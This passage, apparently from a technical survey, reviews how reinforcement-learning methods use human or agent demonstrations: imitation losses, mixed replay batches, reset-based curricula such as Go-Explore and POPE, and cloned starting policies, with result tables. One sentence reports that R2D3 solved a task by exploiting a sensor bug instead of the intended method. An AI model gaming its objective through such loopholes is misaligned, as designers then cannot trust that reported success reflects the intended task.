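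The table gives success rates in percent. "With resets" means that some training attempts started from states in the demonstrations.

| Blocks and reward | Filtered imitation loss | The same, with resets | Cloning only | Cloning, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, for the finished tower | 99 | 97 | 65 | 65 |
| 3, for the finished tower | 99 | 89 | 1 | 1 |
| 4, for the finished tower | 1 | 54 | not tested | not tested |
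| 4, for each block | 91 | 73 | 0 | 0 |
| 5, for each block | 49 | 50 | not tested | not tested |
| 6, for each block | 4 | 32 | not tested | not tested |

When Nair and colleagues removed the imitation loss but left the demonstrations in the buffer, the arm took about twice as long to learn to stack three blocks and never learned to stack more. With a reward for each block, it learned to place one extra block and then stop, because continuing risked knocking down blocks that already counted. It kept stacking only when trained with the imitation loss, even though the demonstrations in the buffer included the higher rewards for taller towers. The evidence for the Q-filter is weaker. The filter sped up learning with three blocks but gave mixed results with more, where the experimenters could do only one or two runs per method.

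### A pull that fades

Policy-gradient methods normally have no replay buffer in which to store demonstrations. Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, put the recordings directly into the gradient. Their method, DAPG, moves the policy along

$$\sum_{\text{own steps}} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, A^\pi(s,a) \; + \sum_{\text{recorded steps}} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\; \lambda_0 \lambda_1^k\, A_{\max},$$

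where $k$ counts the updates so far and $A_{\max}$ is the largest advantage among the learner's own steps. The first sum is the ordinary policy gradient, and the second is behaviour cloning with a shrinking weight. With $\lambda_0 = 0.1$ and $\lambda_1 = 0.95$, a recorded action initially counts as if its advantage were a tenth of the largest one, and this fraction halves about every 13 or 14 updates.

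The learner was a simulated hand with 24 joints, and its policy was first trained by behavior cloning on 25 demonstrations per task. The cloned policy usually failed. In the hammering task, it could often pick up the hammer but seldom swung it near the nail. The demonstrations also showed how to hit the nail, but that part was of little use until the hand could hold the hammer properly. The second sum keeps the demonstrations in training until then.

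With only a reward for completing each task, DAPG reached a 90% success rate at hammering after the equivalent of 6.1 hours of robot time. The same algorithm without demonstrations took 50 hours, even with a shaped reward. Moving a ball to a target took 5.8 hours instead of 98, and opening a door 4.7 instead of 16. Without demonstrations, the algorithm never learned these three tasks from the completion reward alone. The hand trained with DAPG also moved more naturally and was more robust to changes in the ball's size and mass. In a fourth task, turning a pen, a trained agent provided the demonstrations because people couldn't feel the pen in virtual reality.

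The hand had learned to move the ball after 52 updates, when the weight on the demonstrations had fallen to 7% of its starting value. The weight falls with each update regardless of the learner's progress, so a much slower learner could lose the demonstrations' help before benefiting from it. Rajeswaran and colleagues found that the exact settings mattered little in their tasks. DAPG also far outperformed DDPGfD, but the gap may reflect the underlying algorithms more than how they used demonstrations, because plain DDPG had failed in these tasks even with shaped rewards.

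### How much of each batch

In DQfD and DDPGfD, prioritised sampling determines the mix of recorded and new experience. Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2019) set the mix directly in *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems*. Their agent, R2D3, draws each item in a training batch from the demonstrations with a fixed probability. It has a memory and uses no imitation loss. They tested it on eight tasks in a simulated 3D world, where shapes, colours and positions change with every attempt and the agent sees only what is in front of it. In one task, it has to find a bat, knock a ball off a pedestal, carry the ball to a sensor and walk through the door that opens.

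With 100 human demonstrations per task, R2D3 learned six of the eight tasks and did better than the average demonstrator in four. Behavioral cloning, R2D3 without demonstrations and R2D3 without its memory learned none of the tasks. Gulcehre and colleagues then trained 120 agents, using four settings for the share of demonstrations in each training batch. Smaller shares worked better, and it was important that the average could fall below one demonstration sequence per batch. Gulcehre and colleagues suspect that larger shares made the agent fit the demonstrations too closely. Another possible reason is that people rarely demonstrate useless actions, so only the agent's own failures can correct value estimates that are too high.

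Even a tiny share of demonstration data changed how the agent explored. In a task that required pushing a block onto a sensor, R2D3 moved the blocks far more often than the agent without demonstrations, which drifted around the room. It did so billions of steps before it could solve the task reliably. R2D3 also wasn't limited to the demonstrators' methods. In one task, people stacked two objects to keep a sensor pressed, but R2D3 found a bug that left the sensor on after it was pressed in the right way.

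*Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (Ball, Smith and colleagues, 2023) uses a much larger share of earlier data. Its method, RLPD, takes half of every batch from that data and half from the agent's own play. RLPD does not pretrain on the recordings or use an imitation loss, and it makes many updates per step with a large set of critics. Equal mixing alone was not enough, because the critic's values for actions missing from the data sometimes grew without limit.

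RLPD's remedy is layer normalisation, which rescales the activity inside the network to a fixed overall size. If $\psi(s,a)$ is the output of the critic's last normalised layer and $w$ the weights that turn it into a Q-value, then

$$|Q(s,a)| \le \|w\| \, \|\psi(s,a)\|.$$

Normalisation limits the size of $\psi$, so no action, in the data or not, can get a value far beyond what $w$ allows. DQfD's margin loss also countered overestimation of untried actions, by pushing their values below that of the demonstrator's action. RLPD's limit doesn't favour the demonstrator, so the method can also use poor data and the agent is free to try new actions. RLPD improved on earlier methods by up to 2.5 times across a range of benchmarks.

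R2D3's tiny share and RLPD's half may be consistent. R2D3's task layouts changed with every attempt, so 100 demonstrations covered few of the situations the agent encountered. RLPD's benchmarks included both large recorded datasets and small sets of demonstrations.

These agents are now mostly of historical interest, but newer systems still keep a permanent store of demonstrations that supplies a fixed share of each batch, and still make many updates per step. *SERL* (2024), a software package for training physical robots, uses RLPD as its core algorithm. *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds training phases to RLPD but keeps its half-and-half batches, which DEMO³ also uses. RLPD needs neither the margin loss nor the Q-filter, so systems built on it omit both.

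### Values computed from the recording

Half-and-half batches still leave the critic to work the reward back from the end of each recording. Basiri Azad and Boedecker (2025), in *Fill in the Blanks*, skip this step. If a demonstration succeeds at step $T$ and earns a reward of 1 there, the return from step $t$ is known exactly, and the method uses it as the training target for the recorded action:

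$$Q(s_t, a_t) \leftarrow \gamma^{T-t}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the first right action in the lock starts with a value of 0.83 and the last with 1. The discount factor matters more than usual here. Over 100 steps, a $\gamma$ of 0.99 gives the first state a value of 0.37, but 0.95 gives it only 0.006, which is easy to lose in the noise of an untrained network.

A clumsy demonstration takes longer and so gives lower values, which the agent can later improve on. In a task without randomness, these values never exceed what the best policy could achieve, but in a random task, one lucky success can make a bad action look good.

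With neural networks, the method trains on one batch of recorded steps and one of new steps. It predicts which of several ranges a value falls into instead of the value itself, to limit overestimates. With ten demonstrations from a trained agent, it learned two standard simulated control tasks, landing a spacecraft and running on two legs, from a reward for success alone. A conventional learner failed on both, and training it on half recorded and half new steps helped only a little. This comparison is a weak test of RLPD, since Ball and colleagues had already found that mixing alone was not enough. One demonstration was also enough for the method to learn, and demonstrations from a less skilled agent mainly slowed learning. The experiments used three runs per setting, and Basiri Azad and Boedecker describe the environments as relatively simple.

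### One outside solution in a group of eight

Language models trained with GRPO have a problem when every answer in a group is wrong. *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by adding a correct solution from another source to the group. Its method, LUFFY, combines seven answers from the model being trained with one from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. The demonstrator here is another program, but the calculation would be the same for a human solution.

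LUFFY uses a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If all seven of the model's answers fail and the outside solution succeeds, the mean is 1/8. The outside solution gets an advantage of +0.875 and each failure gets −0.125, whereas ordinary GRPO, with only the model's failures, would give zeros. The update therefore makes the outside solution more likely and the failures less likely. If four of the seven answers succeed, the mean rises to 5/8, and the outside solution gets +0.375, the same as each of the model's own successes. If all seven succeed, every advantage is zero. The demonstration's influence therefore shrinks as the model succeeds more often, without a schedule like DAPG's.

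The outside solution does not come from the model's own policy, which the policy gradient assumes. The standard correction multiplies each update by the ratio

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_\phi(a \mid s)},$$

the probability of the action under the learner's policy divided by its probability under the demonstrator's. For a language model, an action is the next token. Saved solutions usually come without the demonstrator's probabilities, and the two models may divide text into different tokens. Yan and colleagues therefore set $\pi_\phi$ to 1, as if DeepSeek-R1 could have written nothing else.

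A full correction would remove most of the benefit of demonstrations here. If the demonstrator always opens the lock and the learner picks at random, the ratio for the whole attempt is $2^{-20}$, so the demonstration would count for almost nothing. LUFFY applies the ratio to one token at a time, which would give each step in the lock a weight of 1/2.

This still gives little weight to unfamiliar tokens. With $\pi_\phi = 1$, a token's weight is the probability the model already gives it, such as 0.9 for an obvious token and 0.01 for a surprising one. Training therefore mostly reinforces what the model would have written anyway and neglects the steps it lacks. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. In the experiments, it collapsed faster than with ordinary training, so the model's answers became nearly identical. Accuracy rose quickly at first,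 then levelled off and ended about where it did with training on the model's own answers.

LUFFY's remedy replaces the ratio $x$ with

$$f(x) = \frac{x}{x + 0.1}.$$

A token's weight in the gradient then becomes $0.1\,\pi_\theta/(\pi_\theta + 0.1)^2$. A token with a probability of 0.01 gets a weight of 0.083, and one with a probability of 0.9 gets 0.09. The weight peaks at 0.25 for tokens with a probability of 0.1. With this change, entropy stayed higher than in ordinary training and accuracy continued to improve.

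The table gives average scores for a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 45,000 problems with solutions from DeepSeek-R1.

| Training | Six mathematics tests | Three tests in other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 44.1 | 47.5 |
| Own answers only | 45.5 | 57.3 |
| Own answers plus a separate imitation loss | 40.1 | 46.0 |
| Imitation first, then own answers | 48.2 | 44.8 |
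| LUFFY | 50.1 | 57.8 |

LUFFY scored 4.6 points higher in mathematics than training on the model's own answers, but only half a point higher elsewhere. The gap with imitation was larger, since each of the three forms of imitation lowered the model's scores outside mathematics by about ten points or more. LUFFY also needed only 59% of the computing time of imitation followed by reinforcement learning. In a separate run, a weaker model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, trained on hard problems. Its reward fell to zero when it learned only from its own answers, but rose steadily with LUFFY.

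### Why human solutions are hard to copy

Many mathematics problems come with a solution written by a person, so human demonstrations are easy to obtain. But training a model to imitate them often helps little, and in the ExpRL experiments it made the model much worse. Human solutions are short and leave out much of the reasoning, so the next line is often one the model would almost never have written. The model can learn to reproduce such lines without learning the reasoning that leads to them.

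*Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the model write its own version of the human solution instead. The model sees the problem and the first 80% of the sentences in the human solution. Unlike a model trained with POPE, it must then solve the problem from the beginning in its own words. A checker keeps the correct attempts, and the model trains on them together with correct solutions it found without help, before ordinary reinforcement learning begins. Because the model wrote all its training solutions itself, they stay close to its normal way of reasoning. Imitation also ends before reinforcement learning starts, so the later updates need no ratio between two policies.

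Wu and colleagues used a model with 4 billion parameters and 4,428 olympiad-level problems. In 64 attempts per problem, the model solved 68.6% of the problems without hints and 70.8% with them. It solved 5.9% of the problems only with a hint and 3.6% only without one. The model still failed on many problems even when it could see most of the solution. Wu and colleagues attribute this partly to the checker, which can't reliably grade proofs, and partly to the model, which can't always follow advanced human arguments.

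The table shows the percentage of correct answers after reinforcement learning with 16 or 64 attempts per problem. BeyondAIME is a harder set of 100 problems.

| Preparation | Attempts per problem | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 63.2 | 54.3 | 36.1 |
| None | 64 | 67.1 | 60.5 | 39.8 |
| Own correct solutions | 64 | 68.3 | 60.8 | 38.3 |
| Own and hint-guided solutions | 64 | 70.0 | 61.6 | 40.3 |

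Training directly on the human solutions gave much weaker results, both before and after reinforcement learning. Hint-guided solutions improved results on all three tests, but by only 0.5 to 2.9 points over no preparation. Raising the number of attempts from 16 to 64 added 3.7 to 6.2 points without any demonstrations. More attempts therefore helped this model more than the human solutions did, though it could already solve more than two thirds of the training problems in 64 attempts.

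## Demonstrations as starting points

A demonstration records states as well as actions, and a learner can use the states without copying the actions. During training, the agent starts from a state partway through the demonstration and finishes the task in its own way. The policy learns only from the agent's own actions and the task reward, so the update does not favour what the demonstrator did next.

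### Working backwards from the end

If a person has opened the combination lock once, the agent can begin its first attempts in the last state, where one correct action earns the reward and guessing finds it in 2 attempts on average. The agent then starts one state earlier, where it has to guess only one new action because it already knows how to finish. The 20 stages take about 40 attempts in all, compared with a million when every attempt starts from the beginning. Counted in single actions, the total falls from about 2.1 million to 230. For longer locks, the number of attempts grows in proportion to the length, but the number of actions grows with the square of the length, because each stage repeats all the steps learned so far.

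The estimate of 40 attempts assumes that the environment can return to any recorded state. A game emulator can do this by loading a saved copy of its memory, but a physical robot can't restore a half-built table this way. The estimate also assumes that one success teaches a step permanently, but neural networks learn gradually and forget. A network that chose correctly 95% of the time at each step would open the lock from the first state in only 36% of attempts.

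For the lock, a backward sweep over the recording would be even quicker, since it needs no attempts. Starting points are more useful in tasks where copying works badly, because the agent practises in the states its own actions lead to, including the bad ones, and can do better than the demonstrator.

### One demonstration of Montezuma's Revenge

In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, Salimans and Chen (2018) applied the idea to a game in which random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps. At first, their agent started right in front of the first key and only had to jump. Later it started halfway up the ladder to the key, then in front of a skull it had to jump over, then on a rope, and finally at the beginning of the game.

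Over a thousand copies of the game ran in parallel, each starting at or just before the current starting point. When at least 20% of the attempts matched the demonstrator's score for the rest of the game, the starting point automatically moved back. Even a 20% success rate can require accurate play, since an agent would need to be right about 92% of the time at each step to open the 20-step lock that often. Salimans and Chen found the gradual move backwards vital for getting any benefit from the demonstration. A schedule fixed in advance, which other researchers had used on easier tasks, didn't give good results in this game.

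Salimans and Chen, who were novices at the game, recorded the demonstration with a tool that let them rewind and correct mistakes. It scored 71,500 points in about 15 minutes. After two weeks of training on 128 graphics processors, the agent scored 74,500. The best earlier result in their comparison was 41,098. The agent collected diamonds that Salimans and Chen had missed, and it used a key that they hadn't known would reappear after a while.

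However, the agent had learned a narrow route. A common test of robustness uses "sticky" actions, where the game has a 25% chance in each frame of repeating the previous action, whatever the agent chooses. This cut the average score to 10,000. The method also failed on two other games, Gravitar and Pitfall. In these games, the agent didn't transfer what it had learned to similar states, and Salimans and Chen found no settings that worked for the whole sequence of starting points. Training was too expensive to repeat, so the result for Montezuma's Revenge comes from a single run.

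### States the agent finds for itself

Go-Explore, a family of algorithms from the company Uber, uses the same kind of reset without a human demonstration. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, attribute much of the difficulty of exploration to two failings of earlier agents. These agents lose track of promising places they have visited, and they take so many random actions on the way back that they seldom arrive. Go-Explore therefore keeps an archive of visited states and repeats four steps:

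1. Pick a state from the archive, with a preference for promising ones.
2. Return to it by restoring the saved game.
3. Take up to 100 random actions from there, usually repeating the previous one so that the agent keeps moving in one direction.
4. Add any new kind of state to the archive, along with the actions that led there.

To identify new states, the algorithm shrinks each screen to a coarse grey image and treats screens with the same image as one state. HuGE follows a similar loop but uses human comparisons to choose the state.

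The search produces a list of actions that works once, in a game without randomness. To get a policy that can cope with disturbances, Ecoffet and colleagues used the best lists as demonstrations for a modified version of Salimans and Chen's method, with sticky actions during training. The table gives average scores for five of the eleven games they trained on. The scores for the trained policy and the earlier algorithms are with sticky actions.

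| Game | Average human | Best earlier algorithm | Best score found in search | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753 | 11,618 | 24,758 | 43,791 |
| Pitfall | 6,463 | 0 | 6,945 | 6,954 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 26,364 | 60,529 | 95,756 |
| Bowling | 160 | 69 | 247 | 260 |
| Skiing | −4,336 | −10,386 | −4,242 | −3,660 |

The trained policies beat the average human in all eleven games. Agent57 passed the human benchmark at about the same time, but Ecoffet and colleagues point out that it did so in easier and mostly deterministic conditions.

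People can still help this search by specifying which features of a state matter. When Ecoffet and colleagues represented each state by the agent's room, position, level and keys instead of a shrunken screen, the average score in Montezuma's Revenge rose to 1.73 million, above the human record of 1.2 million.

Go-Explore also solved a simulated robot task in which an arm had to put an object on a particular shelf, sometimes behind a latched door, and received a reward only at the end. An ordinary learner found no reward in a billion frames. A policy trained on Go-Explore's own solutions succeeded in 99% of attempts.

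### Objections to resets and determinism

Critics objected that Go-Explore's first results, announced in 2018, depended on two unusual conditions: the algorithm could jump to any saved state, and the game responded identically every time. A post on Alex Irpan's blog, *go explore* (2018), grants that the method makes many assumptions about training and summarizes Uber's reply. Uber argued that most interesting problems involve chance, but nearly all simulators can run without it and can save and restore their state, so a researcher can find a solution under these easier conditions and make it robust afterwards.

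The scores with sticky actions support this reply for Atari. Salimans and Chen's agent had lost most of its score under such disturbances, whereas Go-Explore's policies, which had trained with them, coped. But the reply holds only if a solution found without randomness still exists once randomness returns. Ecoffet and colleagues acknowledge that a search may rely on a lucky sequence that even a perfect player couldn't repeat. This caused no major problem in their experiments, but they expect it could in other domains.

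One version of Go-Explore avoids the objection to resets by playing its way back to a chosen state. A policy learns to follow the best known route there, and the game includes randomness from the start. With the hand-picked features, this version averaged 97,728 points in Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 in Pitfall. It beat earlier algorithms, but the version with resets had reached 1.73 million and 102,571 with the same features. The policy was still improving when training ended, so the gap may overstate how much performance is lost without resets. Once the agent had returned to a state, following the policy towards further goals uncovered over four times as many new states as taking random actions. Jump-Start RL also reaches useful states without resets, by having an existing policy play the first part of each attempt.

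### Generated starting states for robot arms

If a simulator can load any state, a program can also invent states that nobody has ever visited. Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether such states could replace human demonstrations. The user of their system, OmniReset, names the object to move, its goal positions and the area in which the robot works. The system then generates four kinds of starting state:

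- The object lies somewhere on the table and the gripper is anywhere in the workspace.
- The object lies on the table with the gripper close to a possible grasp.
- The gripper already holds the object in the air.
- The object is at or near its goal, for example a peg partly inserted in a hole, with the gripper touching it.

To find states near the goal, the system places the object at the goal and knocks it loose with small random forces. The simulator rejects physically impossible states. Training draws equally from all four kinds of starting state, in no particular order. Although no rule moved the starting point, the agent learned roughly backwards, succeeding first from states near the goal and later from the rest.

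Yin and colleagues compared OmniReset with three learners that each had 100 successful demonstrations. One added a cloning term to the policy gradient, one earned a bonus for following a demonstration, and one started from demonstrated states chosen according to its success rate, much as Salimans and Chen's agent did. All three made some progress when the object always started in nearly the same place. When it could start anywhere in a large area, they learned to finish the task from near the goal but struggled to complete it from the beginning. OmniReset learned all six tasks. It succeeded in 95% of simulated attempts at inserting a peg, 94% at screwing on a table leg and 90% at fitting a drawer.

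For these tasks, the starting states didn't have to come from a human, and their variety mattered more than whether they came from an expert. A hundred demonstrations cover only a narrow part of the possible states. Thousands of demonstrations might have worked as well, but Yin and colleagues didn't test this. Their result also required a lot of simulation. With fewer parallel simulations, the agent learned to finish from near the goal but not to solve the whole task.

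Two features make this an incomplete test of sparse rewards. The reward included terms for bringing the gripper close to the object and the object close to its goal, so the agent had guidance even before it succeeded. Every task also involved moving one rigid object to a known place, so a program could easily generate useful intermediate states. Yin and colleagues expect difficulties with complex shapes, two-armed robots and multi-fingered hands, for which good grasps are harder to compute.

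### A solution prefix as a reset

A language model's state is the text so far, so a trainer can reset it to any point in a written solution by supplying the text up to that point. Programs cannot easily generate sensible partial solutions to hard mathematics problems, but many of these problems come with a complete human solution that the trainer can cut short.

Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, use human solutions this way. The name stands for "privileged on-policy exploration", since the model sees privileged information during training but learns only from text it writes itself. For each hard problem, the method proceeds as follows:

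1. Cut the human solution at several evenly spaced points.
2. Let the untrained model continue from each of the resulting prefixes.
3. Keep the shortest prefix from which it reaches the right answer at least once. If none works, choose a random prefix shorter than a quarter of the solution.
4. Make a guided version of the problem, which contains the prefix and an instruction to study it and complete the solution.
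5. Train with GRPO on equal numbers of guided and unguided versions, with a reward only for the correct final answer.

A short prefix leaves most of the reasoning to the model, so what it learns is more likely to be useful without the prefix. The unguided versions of the questions give it practice at starting without a prefix, as it must in a test. POPE places the prefix in the question rather than presenting it as the model's own writing, so the model can revisit that part.

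Qu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 256 problems that it had failed to solve in 128 long attempts at each. They compared POPE with two forms of fine-tuning on the same human solutions. One trained the model to reproduce the whole solution, and the other used the human prefix followed by a correct ending that the model had written. The table shows success rates in percent. The hard problems are the training problems without the prefix.

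| Training | Hard problems, 1 attempt | Hard problems, best of 16 | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | HMMT 2025, 1 attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 7.4 | 48.1 | 29.1 |
| GRPO on hard problems | 13.6 | 32.9 | 49.6 | 31.0 |
| POPE | 15.5 | 42.5 | 53.1 | 37.8 |
| Fine-tuning on whole solutions | 2.0 | 12.4 | 33.9 | 24.5 |
| Fine-tuning on prefix and own ending | 5.1 | 24.5 | 38.1 | 30.1 |

POPE mainly widened the range of problems that the model could solve at all. Its success rate in single attempts was only two points higher than plain GRPO's, but its pass@16 was almost ten points higher. The untrained model succeeded in 0.6% of attempts in the final evaluation, and plain GRPO raised this to 13.6%. At the initial rate, at most about one in 22 groups of eight attempts contains a success, which was evidently enough for learning to begin. The experiment therefore shows that prefixes help when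 success is very rare, but it doesn't isolate cases where the model never succeeds.

Both forms of fine-tuning left the model worse at AIME than it had been before training. It is unclear from the paper whether these scores include later reinforcement learning, but in a separate test, the model fine-tuned on prefixes and its own endings still scored below POPE after reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues had obtained a small gain from similar material, but their model wrote each solution entirely in its own words, whereas the training text here began with a passage written by a human. Qu and colleagues also tried LUFFY but couldn't get it to train stably with human solutions.

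They had first tried to explore without human help. A bonus for less predictable word choices made the output increasingly random and solved hardly any additional problems. Allowing larger updates towards rare successes had much the same effect. Rewarding the model directly for pass@k did worse than ordinary training. This reward gives failed attempts some credit when others in the group succeed, so right and wrong answers receive more similar rewards where right ones are already scarce.

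### Why practice with the prefix carries over

Unlike Salimans and Chen, Qu and colleagues never move the starting point back. In the lock example, one fixed starting point halfway along would reduce the number of attempts needed from a million to about 2,000. The agent would need about 1,000 to learn the last ten steps. It would then start from the beginning and still have to find the first ten by blind search, which would take about another 1,000.

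Qu and colleagues think a reasoning model can shorten this search because it often restates, checks and revises earlier steps. When the model goes back over the prefix in its own words during a guided attempt, it produces reasoning that it could also reach unaided. If the attempt succeeds, training reinforces this reasoning about the early part of the problem as well as the ending.

To test this explanation, they changed the instruction so that the model had to continue from the prefix without repeating, paraphrasing or mentioning any of it. The model trained this way solved more of the guided problems than the original POPE did, but its pass@32 on the unguided problems was lower. The restriction made it easier to learn to finish from the prefix but harder to transfer that skill to the unguided problems.

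The result fits the explanation well, since better training in finishing solutions would otherwise be expected to help in both settings. But it doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that a model that has learned to treat the prefix as unstated background may just have become more dependent on it. Qu and colleagues also compared written solutions to one inequality problem. The model with the original instruction reused several ideas from the human prefix even when the prefix wasn't provided, while the restricted model took a different and shallower approach. One problem is too few to show how common this is.

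### When easy problems get in the way

Qu and colleagues tested whether a model could learn the skills needed for hard problems from easier ones, without human solutions. They added easy problems, which the untrained model solved about 30% of the time, to the 256 hard ones. The table gives success rates on the hard problems in percent.

| Easy problems added | GRPO, 1 attempt | POPE, 1 attempt | GRPO, best of 16 | POPE, best of 16 |
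|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.6 | 15.5 | 32.9 | 42.5 |
| 256 | 8.2 | 14.3 | 23.8 | 38.9 |
| About 1,000 | 2.2 | 14.0 | 25.1 | 36.4 |

Without prefixes, adding 256 easy problems removed about 40% of the gain in single-attempt success on the hard ones, and adding 1,000 removed almost 90%. Pass@16 lost about a third of its gain in both cases. The AIME score rose from 49.6% to 61.9% with 1,000 easy problems, so a trainer who watched only that score would have missed the losses on the hard problems. POPE kept most of its gains on the hard problems and scored just as well on AIME.

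Qu and colleagues attribute the damage to ray interference, an effect that Tom Schaul and colleagues described in 2019. An on-policy learner gets its training signal from tasks on which it already earns some reward, so with GRPO almost every early update comes from the easy problems. Because all problems share one network, these updates can make the approaches needed for the hard problems even rarer. Prefixes counteract this by producing early successes on the hard problems, which then generate updates too. Mixing in easy problems may also leave fewer attempts for each hard one, which would slow learning even without interference. However, this is unlikely to explain all of the damage, since POPE's results held up with the same easy problems added.

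Prakash and Buvanesh found the opposite in graph search, where adding smaller networks enabled a model to solve large ones on which it had never earned a reward. Small and large networks require the same procedure, which is to follow a branch to its end, go back and try the next, whereas two mathematics problems may have almost nothing in common. When Qu and colleagues trained a model on one hard and one easy problem, an unrelated easy problem greatly slowed learning on the hard one. The effect of a closely related easy problem is less clear, because the paper describes it as a slight speed-up in one place and a slowdown in another.

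The starting points also differed. Qu and colleagues' model was already improving on its hard problems, whereas the graph-search model learned nothing from the large networks alone, so the small ones had no progress to disrupt. Even in graph search, the wrong small networks produced something that looks like interference. The average reward levelled off near 0.5 because the model had learned the easy half of the mixture and none of the hard half. Prakash and Buvanesh leave open whether their advice to mix all levels of difficulty extends to mathematics or programming. POPE's figures suggest that this advice is risky for mathematics unless the hard problems come with some guidance.

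### Moving prefixes and strategies without prefixes

Some methods for language models do move the starting point. R3, from *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2024), has the model complete demonstrated solutions from progressively earlier points and rewards only the outcome. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) argues that R3 isn't really a moving curriculum, because it cuts each solution at fixed places such as line breaks and treats every piece as a separate training example. The paper's own method, which adjusts how much of the solution the model sees during training, learned much faster than R3 on a task that involved computing parity (whether a count is odd or even). Qu and colleagues suggest that POPE can do without such adjustments because newer reasoning models backtrack, whereas the earlier work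 mostly used models that wrote short answers.

BREAD starts new attempts from intermediate points in expert solutions. According to Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, TRAPO trains the model to reproduce a selected expert prefix and uses reinforcement learning for the part that the model writes. TRAPO therefore lacks the main feature of POPE, which never trains the model on the human text.

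As with robot arms, the guidance may not have to come from a person. In *The Model Knows Another Way*, Cui, Long and colleagues (2026) grouped a model's own attempts by their internal representations and identified five general strategies that a plain instruction could bring out. The model mostly used a single strategy on any one problem. When all its first attempts failed, switching to the best alternative strategy solved more problems than making the same number of extra attempts in the usual way. Their training method, PSRA, tries each strategy briefly, then gives more attempts to those most likely to produce a mixture of successes and failures.

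PSRA solved 26% of the problems that the model had initially failed, compared with 17% for GRPO. On six mathematics tests, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 34.6% with GRPO. Expert solutions raised the average to 34.9% with BREAD and 35.0% with LUFFY, while PSRA, which uses the model's own strategies, raised it to 36.9%.

PSRA can only bring out strategies the model already has. POPE can introduce an idea from outside, but the model still has to understand it well enough to continue. Qu and colleagues expect that when the model lacks the knowledge a problem requires, a prefix may not be enough and some form of direct training on the human solution may be unavoidable.

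## Baseline policies that act, initialise or restrain the learner

A baseline policy is an existing policy that helps to train a new one. It is often a clone of human behaviour, but it can also be a hand-written controller or an earlier agent. A demonstration records actions only for the states along its path, whereas a policy trained on demonstrations can propose an action in any state, though not always a good one. A baseline policy can initialise the learner, so that training starts from a copy of the baseline's network. It can also act during training, by choosing or influencing some of the actions, or restrain the learner through a penalty for moving away from the baseline.

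A clone that is right 90% of the time at each step opens the combination lock in 12% of attempts, so a learner that starts from it finds the reward almost at once. Credit assignment also becomes easier. Under the clone's policy, taking the right action in the first state leads to success 13.5% of the time, against an average of 12.2% from that state. The action's advantage is therefore about 0.013, compared with less than one millionth under random play, and a few thousand attempts are enough to detect it.

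### A clone of Minecraft players

*Video PreTraining* tested this kind of start on a task that random exploration can't solve. The goal was to make a diamond pickaxe in Minecraft within ten minutes, using the same mouse and keyboard controls people use. Skilled players usually need more than 20 minutes, or about 24,000 actions.

Online Minecraft videos show what players see but not which keys they press. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) recorded about 2,000 hours of paid players' screens and key presses, and trained a network to infer each action from the frames before and after it. It then used this network to label 70,000 hours of online video, and trained a policy to imitate the labelled actions. The policy could chop down trees, but it made only 0.19 crafting tables per hour, compared with 5.44 for the paid players.

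The experimenters then used reinforcement learning, with a reward for each item on the way to the pickaxe. An agent initialised at random received almost no reward and never learned to collect logs reliably, which are normally the first item needed. An agent initialised from the clone learned everything up to mining iron ore and building a furnace, but it didn't learn to smelt the ore. The experimenters suspect that the clone was too unlikely to try smelting even when it had everything it needed.

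A second clone, trained further on videos of the early game, was a better starting point. After 1.3 million episodes of reinforcement learning, the agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, found diamonds in almost 20% and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. People given the same goal had success rates of 57%, 15% and 12%. Earlier agents had found diamonds in about 0.1% of episodes, even with simplified controls.

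This result shows how much the starting policy can matter even in a long task with rewards for intermediate items. Because of those rewards, it remains untested whether a clone could have found the pickaxe from a single final reward.

### How a good start gets lost

An agent can lose a good starting policy within the first updates. In *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning*, Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues (2022) trained an actor-critic agent to a medium level, then kept the actor and replaced the critic with an untrained one. The agent's performance soon collapsed.

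This happens because many actor-critic methods, including DDPG, change the actor to favour whatever the critic rates highest. An untrained critic's ratings are random, so it is unlikely to rate the clone's actions highest. Suppose the critic in the lock ranks the wrong action first in three of the 20 states, and training shifts the actor towards those actions until it chooses correctly only 10% of the time in those states. The success rate then falls from 12% to about one in 6,000. The agent may not recover, because the successes that could have corrected the critic are now rare.

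PPO is less exposed to this problem because its advantage estimates include the rewards that followed each action and because it limits the size of each update. In *The Blindfolded Controller*, Khan, Dixit and colleagues (2026) started PPO from a clone with an untrained critic, and it outperformed PPO from scratch on all seven of their tasks. The clone imitated a pretrained model that chooses actions from a written description of the situation, so it needed no human demonstrations. In a simulated Moon landing, the clone learned from one successful landing by that model. PPO then reached an average return of 200 after 216,000 steps, a level that PPO from scratch didn't reach in a million.

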